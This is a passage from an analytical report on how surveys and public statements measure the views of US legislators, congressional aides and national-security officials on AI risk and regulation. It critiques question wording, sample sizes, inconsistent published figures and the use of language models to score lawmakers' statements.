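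The Forecasting Research Institute, two of whose staff co-wrote the national-security report, surveyed 912 college graduates and found that their estimates of extinction risk depended very heavily on how the question was asked. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw some reference odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The switch to odds and the examples of rare events could both have contributed. Officials who have already thought about AI risk would probably change their answers less, but even a much smaller effect would change a survey's main result.

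Ranges also make it harder to compare two answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61% of the 56 people who gave both figures put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. That total includes 16% who chose the same range for both, so only 45% clearly put the risk above their limit. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might put the risk at 1% and the limit at 4%, or the reverse.

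**Open numeric answers** avoid suggesting a range, but people tend to round them. Rounding 32% to 30% does little harm, but rounding 0.2% to 1% makes the reported risk five times larger, and rounding it to 0 removes the risk entirely. Some people also write 50% to mean they have no idea.

Answers can also cluster at the extremes, as they did when the national-security respondents estimated the chance of loss of control. Few people may then hold the median view, and replacing a handful of respondents can move the median a long way. The split may reflect real disagreement, or some respondents may have been thinking of a brief escape from a test and others of a permanent loss of control. Asking respondents afterward what they had in mind would help to separate the two explanations.

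Respondents make mistakes on more elaborate numeric questions. The national-security survey asked for the years by which advanced AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. These years must be in ascending order, but 19 people, at least one in six respondents, put them in a different order. A web form that flagged such answers immediately would have caught most of them.

Two logically equivalent versions of a question can produce different results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The answers differed between versions on every prediction question, so the paper averaged the two. Giving each version to a random half of the sample at least shows how large the effect is, although in a survey of 100 legislators each half would have only 50 people.

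Officials are also often overconfident in their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national-security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time. Asking for numbers can make this worse. In the survey experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national-security professionals became more overconfident when they had to express their estimates as numbers, especially the weakest forecasters.

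Officials' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe may be too high or too low. Friedman found that officials were prone to false positives, too readily accepting false statements as true. But overconfidence also makes very low estimates too low, so an official who says 1% may be understating the risk. Survey designers can reduce these errors by training respondents before they answer, since two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

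Agree-disagree scales are the easiest format to answer, but their results are the hardest to interpret because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The statement on extinction risk is also more appealing because famous people signed it. Agreement is also hard to convert into a probability.

### Questions on regulation

People who support regulation can want incompatible laws. Suppose a pollster asks aides whether government or private industry should be mainly responsible for making AI safe, and 80% choose government. That majority could include aides who want a licensing agency, some who would leave enforcement to the courts, and some who only want more public money for testing. An aide who thinks companies should run the tests and officials should check them would still have to choose one.

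Asking respondents to choose between federal and state rules has a similar problem, because the result depends on whether the pollster offers a mixture. The Institute for Family Studies reported that a majority of congressional aides favoured a federal-state hybrid. With only two options, those aides would have had to pick one level of government, and either result could have been reported as a clear preference. Even the "hybrid" option leaves open which state laws would survive, which is the most important question in a preemption bill.

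A middle option can obscure respondents' views just as much. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, the most popular answer was "balanced", at 38%, but most politicians would describe their own bill as balanced. The researchers saw a slight lean towards caution in the remaining answers, 32% to 29%, but the difference is about three people.

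Asking about named measures is more informative, but support for the parts of a bill does not guarantee support for the whole. If 70% of legislators support each of three measures, anywhere from 10% to 70% could support all three. Respondents may also approve of a measure because the pollster hasn't mentioned its cost or who would enforce it.

The cybersecurity section of the national-security survey shows that most respondents can favour regulation without a majority agreeing on its form. Of the 42 people who answered, 93% favoured some regulatory standard, but 36% wanted a mixture of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% wanted standards set sector by sector and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. According to Chief Executive, lawmakers at the Yale event also agreed that AI needed some regulation but not on what form it should take.

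A survey question gives better evidence of support for a bill when it closely matches the bill's text. In the national-security survey, 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from nuclear launch or detonation decisions, but left out a separate proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting. The survey result is good evidence that the respondents would support the approved language, but it doesn't show what they thought about targeting.

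### Answering on someone else's behalf

An aide who reports a member's priorities, as in the Punchbowl News survey, might rely on private conversations, the member's press releases or the aide's own opinion. Readers can't tell from the published percentage which sources the aides used.

The survey also counts aides, not members. If a chief of staff and a press secretary from the same office both reply, their member counts twice. The share of members who consider such legislation important could therefore be higher or lower than the 63% of aides who say their member does.

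Pollsters can improve proxy reports by asking aides for their own opinion as well as the member's. If the two nearly always match, aides may be projecting their views onto their employers, although members also tend to hire people who agree with them. Pollsters can also check some of the answers against the members' public statements, if they can do so without revealing who answered.

### Answering for an audience

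**Social desirability** is the tendency to give answers that will make a good impression. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) consider the idea too vague because it doesn't specify whose approval respondents want or why they care. They prefer the term "sensitivity bias", which also covers concerns about practical consequences, such as losing money or being put in danger.

Different audiences want different answers about AI risk. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, so an official there may find it awkward to admit serious worry. The same official may feel some pressure to sound concerned when answering a think tank that studies catastrophic risk. Readers can't correct for this bias unless they know which audience the respondent had in mind.

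Researchers can hide individual answers with a list experiment. They show a random half of the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My party is wrong about AI". If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. Vis and Stolwijk describe a list experiment in which Meng and colleagues surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders in China, who had obvious reasons to conceal their opinions.

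List experiments need large samples. If the number of statements that people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about ±39 percentage points with 100 MPs and about ±11 with 1,377 officials. *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, PoliSciData's summary of research by Blair and colleagues, reports that sensitivity bias was often less than 10 points across 30 years of list experiments. For a survey of legislators, a direct question with a credible promise of confidentiality is therefore usually better.

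**Strategic answering** means giving a false or exaggerated answer to influence what others do with the published results. For example, an MP who wants a strict law might rate every AI risk as extreme. Confidentiality doesn't prevent this, because the exaggeration still affects the published total. Political elites also talk to each other, as Vis and Stolwijk point out, so several could answer in the same way. If ten of 111 respondents raised their answers from 5% to 10%, the share reporting a risk of at least 10% would rise by nine percentage points.

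Researchers can't easily establish how often elites misreport their beliefs, but the median is less vulnerable to misreporting than the average. If the median estimate is 33%, a respondent who believes 60% but writes 100% raises the average without changing the median. For forecasts of legislation, researchers could also reward accuracy with a donation to the respondent's chosen charity.

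## Surveying Congress and its staff

Most polls described as surveys of Congress actually poll its staff. Members seldom answer pollsters, and an aide often decides whether a member sees the questionnaire.

The exceptions tend to come from groups that members already belong to. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning members, nearly all Democrats, surveyed its members about a Republican plan to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. A super-majority opposed the plan, and the caucus made that its official position. This is first-hand evidence from legislators, but mostly from one wing of one party. The members presumably knew that their answers would set the caucus's public position, so the result shows what they would commit to publicly, which may differ from what they would say in private.

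Aides are easier to reach than members of Congress, but few respond to surveys. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, emailed more than 2,700 senior aides in the second half of 2023. Its *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that only 138 completed the survey, a response rate of 5%. At that rate, a pollster who invited one senior aide from each of the 535 offices would hear from about 27. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* sent out 8,485 questionnaires in 2017 and received 441 responses, also about 5%. Its published margin of error, 4.5 points, is what the formula for a random sample gives after the correction for a small population. That margin doesn't account for any differences between the aides who replied and the 95% who didn't.

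Many aides have good reason to keep quiet. In Roll Call's *Staffers Can Let It All Hang Out in Pseudonymous Cloakroom* (2015), Ted Henderson, a former House aide who built an anonymous messaging app for staff, complained that the usual email lists tie every remark to a work address, so it is "attributed to both you and your boss".

A pollster has to check that respondents really work in Congress without making them feel identified. In early 2022 the Congressional Progressive Staff Association asked for a congressional email address as proof, and still received over 500 completed surveys on working conditions, according to The New Republic. But the group's name probably attracted more Democrats, as one of its leaders admitted in Roll Call's *Living paycheck to paycheck a reality for some Hill staffers, survey finds* (2022). Respondents didn't have to give their boss's party, so nobody could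 measure or correct the tilt.

### What an aide's answer can stand for

Pollsters can ask congressional aides for their own opinions, their member's views, or predictions about what Congress will do. Punchbowl News includes all three kinds of question in one questionnaire. In June 2023, it asked 146 senior aides which House leader they considered more effective, whether the member they worked for supported a ban on TikTok, and how long Kevin McCarthy would remain speaker. Only a question's wording shows whose opinion a percentage describes, and journalists often omit the wording when they write up the results.

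Reporters also tend to treat aides as stand-ins for members. Roll Call's *Survey* (2020), an article on how aides viewed Congress's response to the coronavirus, stated this assumption openly. It began a claim about what "many on Capitol Hill" believed with the words "If the aides reflect their bosses".

Whether aides can report their member's view probably depends on how openly the member has discussed the issue. In the June 2023 survey, 20% of aides answered "neither" or "don't know" when asked whether their member supported sending F-16 fighter jets to Ukraine. The figure was 32% for TikTok and 23% for the importance of AI legislation. Asked whether their member thought Senator Dianne Feinstein should retire early, which few members would discuss openly, 47% said they didn't know. Most aides therefore believed they knew where their member stood on AI in 2023. They could still have been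 wrong, as senior aides often are about what their members' constituents want.

Aides' own opinions matter because aides draft bills and brief the members who vote on them. Aides who worry about AI could influence legislation even if few members share the worry. However, congressional staff change quickly. The Dreier Roundtable, a public affairs programme at Claremont McKenna College, puts their average tenure at 3.1 years and reports that about 65% plan to leave Congress within five years. Many of the aides polled in 2023 had probably left by 2026.

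### The Canvass

Punchbowl News runs its survey of aides, the Canvass Capitol Hill, with LSG, a public affairs firm. LSG conducts the survey online, and ran it in February, April, June, September and November of 2023, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2023* (2023). Respondents are anonymous and volunteer for a general survey of Washington politics, so few are likely to have joined because of AI. Because they volunteer, the survey has no response rate in the usual sense.

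The samples are small. LSG had 118 respondents in February 2024, 148 in June 2024 and 135 in September 2024. By November 2025 the number had fallen to 85, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). Those 85 people worked in at most 85 offices, fewer than one in six of those in Congress. Forty-four respondents worked for Republicans and 41 for Democrats, and about half had worked in Congress for more than ten years. Communications directors, who handle the member's public message, made up 23% of the sample, twice the share of legislative directors, who oversee policy.

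The Canvass has included at least four questions on AI policy:

| When | What aides judged | All | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Congress is likely to pass AI regulation this year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| 2023 | Legislation on AI's risks is important to the member | 63% | 71% | 55% |
| November 2025 | Congress is likely to pass preemption of state AI rules in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
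| April 2026 | A federal AI framework is likely to pass this Congress | 11% | 5% | 18% |

The 13% and the 11% don't establish a flat trend, because aides were judging different things. In 2023 Punchbowl News asked how likely Congress was to "pass legislation to address each of the following issues this year", and "Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation" was one of eleven issues. That could have meant almost any rule about AI.

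LSG ran the later survey from 6 to 24 April 2026, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*. This time Punchbowl News asked aides about a "Federal AI framework" over the period to the end of the 119th Congress, in early January 2027. The White House had sent Congress its own AI framework on 20 March, which called for overriding state laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) reports. Many aides probably had that plan in mind, and some of those who wanted strict rules on AI companies may have hoped it would fail.

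Democratic aides were slightly more hopeful about AI regulation in 2023, but Republican aides were more hopeful about the AI framework in 2026. Aides may expect the bills they like to pass, or the party in power may be more optimistic about all legislation. The November 2025 results support the second explanation. Republican aides, whose party controlled Congress and the White House, gave better odds than Democratic aides to all ten measures, from farm aid to energy permits, by an average of 19 points. The gap on AI preemption was 27 points, but most of it could reflect this general optimism. In April 2026 the party gap on the AI framework was 13 points, the smallest for any of the five bills listed. In 2023, when the parties shared power, neither side was consistently more hopeful.

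Chance could also explain some of these differences. Punchbowl's slides of the 2023 and 2026 AI results don't give sample sizes. If the April 2026 survey was as small as the one in November 2025, with about 43 aides from each party, a gap of up to 13 points could arise by chance even in a random sample. With 75 aides from each party, the figure would be 10 points. The five-point gap on AI regulation in 2023 could easily be due to chance at any sample size the Canvass has reported. The 16-point gap on what members considered important is borderline. Even in Republican offices, though, 55% of aides said that AI legislation was important to their member, while 22% called it unimportant.

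In November 2025, most aides gave one of the two "somewhat" answers when asked whether preemption would pass, with 48% saying "somewhat unlikely" and 21% "somewhat likely". Another 22% thought it very unlikely, and only 4% thought it very likely.

### How well aides forecast

The Canvass has run long enough that some of the aides' forecasts can be checked against events. In a 2021 edition, 78% of aides expected Republicans to control the House after the 2022 midterm elections and 70% expected Democrats to keep the Senate, according to The Washington Times (2021). Both predictions were correct. In September 2025, 79% of aides told Punchbowl News that a government shutdown was likely that year, and one began within weeks.

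Aides were much worse at predicting upheavals. In June 2023, 55% thought McCarthy would remain speaker for the entire Congress and only 18% gave him six months or less. The House removed him in October. Only 13% expected the House to expel George Santos, a New York Republican facing criminal charges, but it did so in December, according to the year-end review by Punchbowl News. In February 2024, five months before President Biden left the race, most aides thought he would win re-election.

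Respondents also overestimated how much Congress would get done. Asked in 2023 about the list that included AI regulation, 82% expected Congress to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority that year, and 61% expected it to pass a farm bill. Congress did not finish the aviation law until May 2024, and the farm bill was still on Punchbowl's list in April 2026.

Most of the aides were right about AI in 2023, when Congress passed no general law regulating it. They deserve only modest credit, because most bills fail and anyone who always predicts failure will usually be right. The low figure for AI is more informative, however, because the same aides were generally too optimistic about other bills.

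Nobody can score the 2026 forecast until the 119th Congress ends. In early June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a bipartisan AI framework in the House, too late for the April respondents to consider it. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan hoped for action before the end of the year but faced growing opposition and had little time left on the calendar. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* said the chances of any AI bill passing in 2026 were shrinking by the day.

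### Capitol Pulse

The second regular poll of aides, Capitol Pulse, asks what they themselves want. It comes from CNCT, a networking app for congressional staff. David Tennent, a former digital director for a Republican congressman, paid for the app out of savings and planned to earn money from targeted marketing and events, according to Roll Call's *Networking hasn’t bounced back from COVID-19* (2022). When the app launched in March 2022, only people with House or Senate email addresses could join. CNCT also sends a daily newsletter with "Congressional Staff Insights", job listings and local deals. The poll's respondents presumably come from the app's users and the newsletter's readers.

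Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from HillFaith, a Christian ministry for congressional aides. HillFaith's *Majority of Congressional Aides Reject the Increasing Use of Profanity* (2026), a press release on another Capitol Pulse survey, describes that survey as part of "a broader effort by HillFaith and its partners" to track aides' views. The ministry may therefore be involved in the polling, though its reports on the AI questions name no outside sponsor. They also omit the number of respondents, the survey dates and the full question wording.

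In the best-known result, 86% of aides chose government over private industry to regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* explains that this figure is the average of 77% for Republican aides and 96% for Democratic aides. A simple average is correct only if equal numbers of aides from each party responded.

The rest of the figures have a more serious problem. An overall percentage is an average of the subgroups' percentages, weighted by size, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The table shows two Capitol Pulse questions. The second, from HillFaith's *Most Congressional Staffers Are Thumbs Down on Facebook AI*, was about AI-generated content on Facebook.

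| Group | Government should regulate AI | AI content on Facebook is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Republican aides | 77% | 61% |
| Democratic aides | 96% | 71% |
| Under 30 | 94% | 62% |
| Over 30 | 88% | 45% |
| House | 84% | 57% |
| Senate | 93% | 78% |

On regulation, both age groups are above 86%. If every respondent gave their age, the overall figure must have been at least 88%, and the Senate figure limits it to at most 93%. An overall figure of 88% would require a sample that was at most 42% Republican, or at most 47% if every figure were rounded in the direction that allows the largest Republican share.

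Another Capitol Pulse survey points to a very different mix. According to HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Strong Skepticism Among Congressional Aides* (2026), 63% of aides did not think President Trump was serious about seeking a third term. Among Republicans the figure was 81%. Among Democrats, 49% expected Trump to try and 17% were undecided, which leaves 34%. If *r* is the Republican share of the sample, then:

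81*r* + 34(1 − *r*) = 63

This gives *r* = 29/47, or about 62%. With that share of Republicans, the figure for government regulation would be 84%, even further below the figures for the two age groups. Either the sample's makeup varies greatly between surveys, or some of the published numbers are wrong.

The Facebook results are even stranger. The breakdown by party implies an overall figure of at least 61%, while the breakdown by age implies one of at most 62%. Both can hold only if nearly all the respondents were Republicans under 30. It is more likely that many people skipped the question about age or that someone made a mistake in the tables. Publishing the number of respondents in each group would settle the question.

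Large majorities of the respondents in both parties still preferred government to private industry, and no weighting can bring the total below 77%. The result is less reliable when applied to Congress as a whole. The question also seems to have offered no third answer, since the two shares add up to 100% in each party.

Simple averaging distorts the result on federal and state rules even less, because aides from the two parties were less than a point apart. In HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% of aides wanted a mixture of the two and 37% wanted federal rules only. State rules alone and regulation by executive order got 3% each.

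HillFaith also says support for a mixture was consistent across party, gender, age and position, which is harder to believe. Support was 77% among Republican women and 57.5% among all Republicans. If women made up more than about 28% of the Republican respondents, fewer than half of the Republican men supported a mixture. In the November 2025 Canvass, 37% of the Republican aides were women.

The wording may also have increased support for the mixed option. Both HillFaith and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that publicised the result, describe that option as a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulations. If respondents saw "reasonable" in only one of the four options, some would have chosen it for that word alone.

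The Institute for Family Studies presented the finding as the view of "those who draft America's laws", and gave their average age as 27. That seems too low, because the Dreier Roundtable puts about 60% of congressional staff under 35 and 75% under 40. For the overall average to be 27, the aides under 35 would have to average less than 20. Perhaps 27 is closer to the average age of CNCT users. Either way, Capitol Pulse probably reaches a much younger group than the Canvass does. In November 2025, 3% of the Canvass's respondents were under 25 and 38% were over 40.

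On a third question, 63% of aides opposed government stakes in private AI companies, according to HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*. This is again the midpoint of the party figures, 72% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Weighting those figures for a sample that was 62% Republican would give 61%.

The parties differed more in how strongly aides felt than in the overall totals. Two-thirds of Democratic aides were strongly opposed, compared with 30% of Republicans. HillFaith found this surprising, given the Democrats' record of favouring a larger federal government. But the Trump administration would have held the shares, and many Democratic aides may have answered with that in mind. The split could be different under a Democratic president.

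The write-up on ownership also wrongly describes the somewhat opposed as "24 percent being Republican", as though Republicans made up 24% of that group. The figure makes sense only as the share of Republicans who were somewhat opposed, since the four answers for each party add up to exactly 100%. HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* has the same problem. It reports that 29% of regular AI users are Republicans and 16% are Democrats, which would leave more than half of the users in neither party. Almost certainly, 29% of Republican aides and 16% of Democratic aides use AI regularly. Anyone who quotes Capitol Pulse from these reports should check which group each percentage is based on.

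### Penta Group

Penta Group's 2026 survey is far larger, with 2,060 respondents, and is mainly about how people in government use AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of respondents say AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common purposes are background research on policy (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

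Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% to 23%). Democrats were more likely to avoid it entirely (13% to 5%). Axios suggests that this gap could affect how lawmakers understand and eventually regulate AI. This is possible, but the survey can't show it because it mixes people from very different workplaces.

Axios' article describes the respondents as policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. The Axios newsletter calls the same 2,060 people "senior staffers", and Penta's description adds "key opinion formers". A legislative director, a Treasury appointee and a well-connected commentator have different jobs and different rules about which software they may use.

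Workplace was also closely tied to party in 2026, because the administration's appointees were overwhelmingly Republican. Suppose that 57% of congressional aides in both parties use AI every day, and that 81% of the administration's appointees do. If half of the Republican respondents are appointees and none of the Democrats are, daily use will be 69% among Republicans and 57% among Democrats, matching the published figures even though party has no effect on AI use in this example.

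The example is invented, and party may well matter. Capitol Pulse, which covers only congressional staff, also found more regular use among Republicans, so workplace is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Results for each party within Congress would show how much of the gap workplace explains. Similarly, part of the rise from 17% to 27% could have come from a larger share of heavy users in the 2026 sample.

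In one policy question, Penta Group asked which areas were "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation", and 51% of respondents put AI among their top three. Cryptocurrency came next at 34%, followed by healthcare costs at 27%. The percentages on Penta's chart add up to 284%, so the average respondent picked nearly three areas, presumably including many people who want little new regulation of anything. The result is good evidence that this group ranked AI first among the 18 areas listed, but much weaker evidence of how many respondents want AI regulation, and it doesn't show what kind they want.

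The survey ran from 3 February to 20 April 2026, and the White House released its framework on 20 March. Publicity about the framework may have pushed AI up the list for those who answered later. With more than 2,000 respondents, Penta could check this by comparing answers from before and after the release.

### Extinction, loss of control and superintelligence

No published poll appears to have asked members of Congress or their aides about human extinction, loss of control or superintelligence. The closest is the 2023 Canvass question on the "potential risks" of AI development, a phrase that could cover anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Despite the word "Policymakers" in its title, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* discusses the institute's survey of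 national-security professionals.

In April 2026, lawmakers from both parties discussed their worries about AI at a House subcommittee roundtable. They raised practical concerns, such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, as well as fears of "destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. *What Washington Says About AGI* uses public statements, not a survey, to identify roughly 20 members of Congress who take the prospect of AGI seriously.

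The gap probably has more to do with who pays for polls than with reluctance to answer. Lobbyists and companies want to know which bills will pass, and they have little use for a chief of staff's estimate of the chance of extinction.

A standing survey like the Canvass could fill the gap with three questions about one clearly defined event, such as humans permanently losing control of an AI system within ten years. Aides would first estimate the probability of the event. They would then say whether their member has ever raised the subject in the office, which they can report without guessing at the member's beliefs. Finally, they would predict whether Congress will hold a hearing on it within the year, a forecast that could later be checked. With about 100 respondents the results would be rough, but no such figures currently exist for Congress.

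## Reading legislators' views from their public statements

Members of Congress who ignore pollsters still give speeches, question witnesses and sponsor bills. A researcher can collect this material, classify it and publish a result for each member by name, which isn't possible with an anonymous poll. Two attempts at this appeared in 2026. A reporter at NOTUS sorted 256 members by hand, and a writer on the online forum LessWrong had language models research and score all of Congress.

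### Choosing what to collect

A legislator's apparent views can depend on which sources a researcher reads. On 16 April 2026, two House subcommittees held a roundtable on AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026) gives the prepared opening remarks of Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, which are about beating China and avoiding red tape. A researcher who collected only press releases would find no anxiety about AI in those remarks.

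The conversation that followed was different, according to a news report that Newsday carried and Rep. Dave Min reposted. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act and imagined that ten years later "the house is on fire". Frost also hoped that AI would cure diseases, so a researcher coding a single quotation from him could label him either worried or hopeful about AI.

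The format probably encouraged frankness, since Burlison called the event an informal discussion and invited members to chime in at any time. Although the report's headline described lawmakers as gathering "quietly", the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) had announced a livestream a week earlier, so the members knew that voters could be watching even as they spoke off the cuff.

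Prepared texts may not be in the member's own words. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers and their staff use AI to write speeches, news releases and questions for hearings. An office that publishes such a text still endorses the position in it, but a strong adjective is weak evidence of how strongly the member feels.

Using one fixed collection of speeches for all legislators removes some of these choices. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) gathered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, dating from January 2023 to April 2026. A deliberately broad keyword search picked out 19,411 of them, and a language model then identified 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. This way, a politician doesn't look more worried just because they give more interviews. But the speeches come from floor debates, so the data would not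 include a remark like Crane's at a subcommittee roundtable.

### Sorting members into camps

Anusha Mathur, the NOTUS reporter, collected public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible and published the results in June 2026. Members usually counted as "critical" if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, and as "positive" if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Those in the centre counted as "mixed". Mathur found enough material on 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents. These add up to 255, one short of the published total of 256, but the error is too small to affect the results.

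Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective".

The rules also mix opinions about AI with opinions about regulation. A Democrat who is enthusiastic about AI but sponsors a safety bill could count as critical. Democrats tend to favour more regulation in general, so these rules would produce some party split even if both parties viewed AI equally favourably. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports a survey in which Democrats and Republicans differed more over AI policy than over AI's likely effects. Chueri and Törnberg avoid the problem by coding separately whether each speech presents AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what remedy it proposes.

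Coding bills instead of statements can reverse the result. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Matt Grossmann describes Heonuk Ha's study of AI bills in Congress, which found Democrats more active and more positive than Republicans in promoting AI. One possible reason is that members who don't want the government to intervene have less reason to write bills.

The party in power has also changed. After accounting for ideology, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg still found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity. Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House when Mathur built the database, so some of the split may reflect who was in power.

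### When the offices objected

Mathur emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their labels. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Communications staff for several Democrats also said they worried that "critical" oversimplified their bosses' views, and Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category.

One of them, Dave Min of California, had said at the April roundtable that unless Congress dealt with the challenges of AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned safety and jobs. Mathur changed Min's label to "mixed".

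A dozen members are about 9% of the 134 Democrats. Without those changes, nearly 70% of Democrats would have been critical, and their split would have looked like the reverse of the Republicans'.

Nothing suggests that these members had changed their minds. Min could easily believe both of his statements, since a technology can be exciting and still cause upheaval. The offices objected to a word that sounds like opposition to AI itself. A label such as "wants more safeguards" would have described the evidence better and might have drawn fewer complaints.

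Mathur saw some Democrats as uncomfortable with appearing fully anti-AI, and suggests campaign money from the AI industry as one reason. The party was also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats that month as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, and a member who hasn't picked a side can comfortably be labeled "mixed".

Most of the complaints were in the same direction. Only one Democrat in the "positive" camp objected, and the only Republican request came from an aide who wanted their boss moved from "mixed" to very positive. If a researcher changes labels only for those who complain, the results partly measure how closely each office monitors its image. Publishing the original label next to the one the office prefers would be better.

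### Scoring members with language models

The LessWrong study *What Washington Says About AGI* came out in January 2026 and cost a few hundred dollars. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each legislator's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the legislators on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk (a threat to humanity as a whole) and how far competition with China drove their views. The study plotted these scores against a measure of each legislator's ideology.

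There was no obvious party split on AGI. The existential-risk plot looked "mostly like noise", but most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus exclusively on it. The author judged all of this by eye, without a statistical test.

The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy, that members change their minds, and that little thought went into the choice of models. Checks of the quotations found at least one minor mistake, and the author agreed with a commenter that a second pass to verify the results would help. The more serious weakness is that nobody compared the scores with a human coder's, beyond some spot-checks.

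That comparison matters because models asked to score texts from 1 to 9 bunch their answers on a few numbers, and different models often agree only moderately at best, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. The LessWrong author averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, a remedy that also worked for Licht and colleagues. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the result is 66. This uses more of the available information, but the 66 looks like moderate concern when the model's probability was split between a high reading and a low one.

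Rankings may be more reliable than scores. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on party manifestos in Japan and South Korea without showing them any text. The models correctly picked which of four parties put most emphasis on an issue 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. They were right only 22% of the time when placing one party on a four-level scale, where giving the same answer every time would have scored 38%. GPT-4o was given quotations, so it should have done better, but when a member had said little, it may have relied on what it had learned about the member or the party.

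Quotations can also mislead when taken out of context. The study lists Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, as taking AGI seriously, though it calls the evidence very limited. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* shows that the quoted remark, about AI escaping a nation's control, was a question to a witness whose testimony she had just summarised. Republican Dusty Johnson, who is not on the list, said at the same hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

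Some statements also fit two scales. At a congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its rogue AI army as a form of AGI, and warned that China was trying to dominate AGI. A coder needs a rule for whether to count this as fear of AI, fear of China or both.

### Why both studies can be right about party

NOTUS found a wide party split and the LessWrong post found almost none on AGI, but they measured different things. The LessWrong post estimates that roughly 20 members of Congress take AGI seriously and names 21, of whom ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans and one is the independent Bernie Sanders. It describes nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, including one "maybe". Most of the other Republicans worry about losing a race to China.

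A Republican and a Democrat can both expect AI to match humans, but one may want the United States to build it first while the other wants strict rules. NOTUS would probably call the first positive and the second critical. A member who thinks AGI is a fantasy might also be critical of AI because of data centres' effect on electricity bills.

Fear of AI doesn't always lead to support for regulation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". But he has also said that being scared of advanced models is not enough reason to legislate, and that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

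The author also noticed that moderates seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme, but didn't put much weight on this pattern. A commenter pointed out that Congress has few moderates, which alone could produce it. For example, if 10% of members in each group were worried, a plot of 170 members on the left, 40 in the middle and 170 on the right would show 17 worried members on each side and four in the middle.

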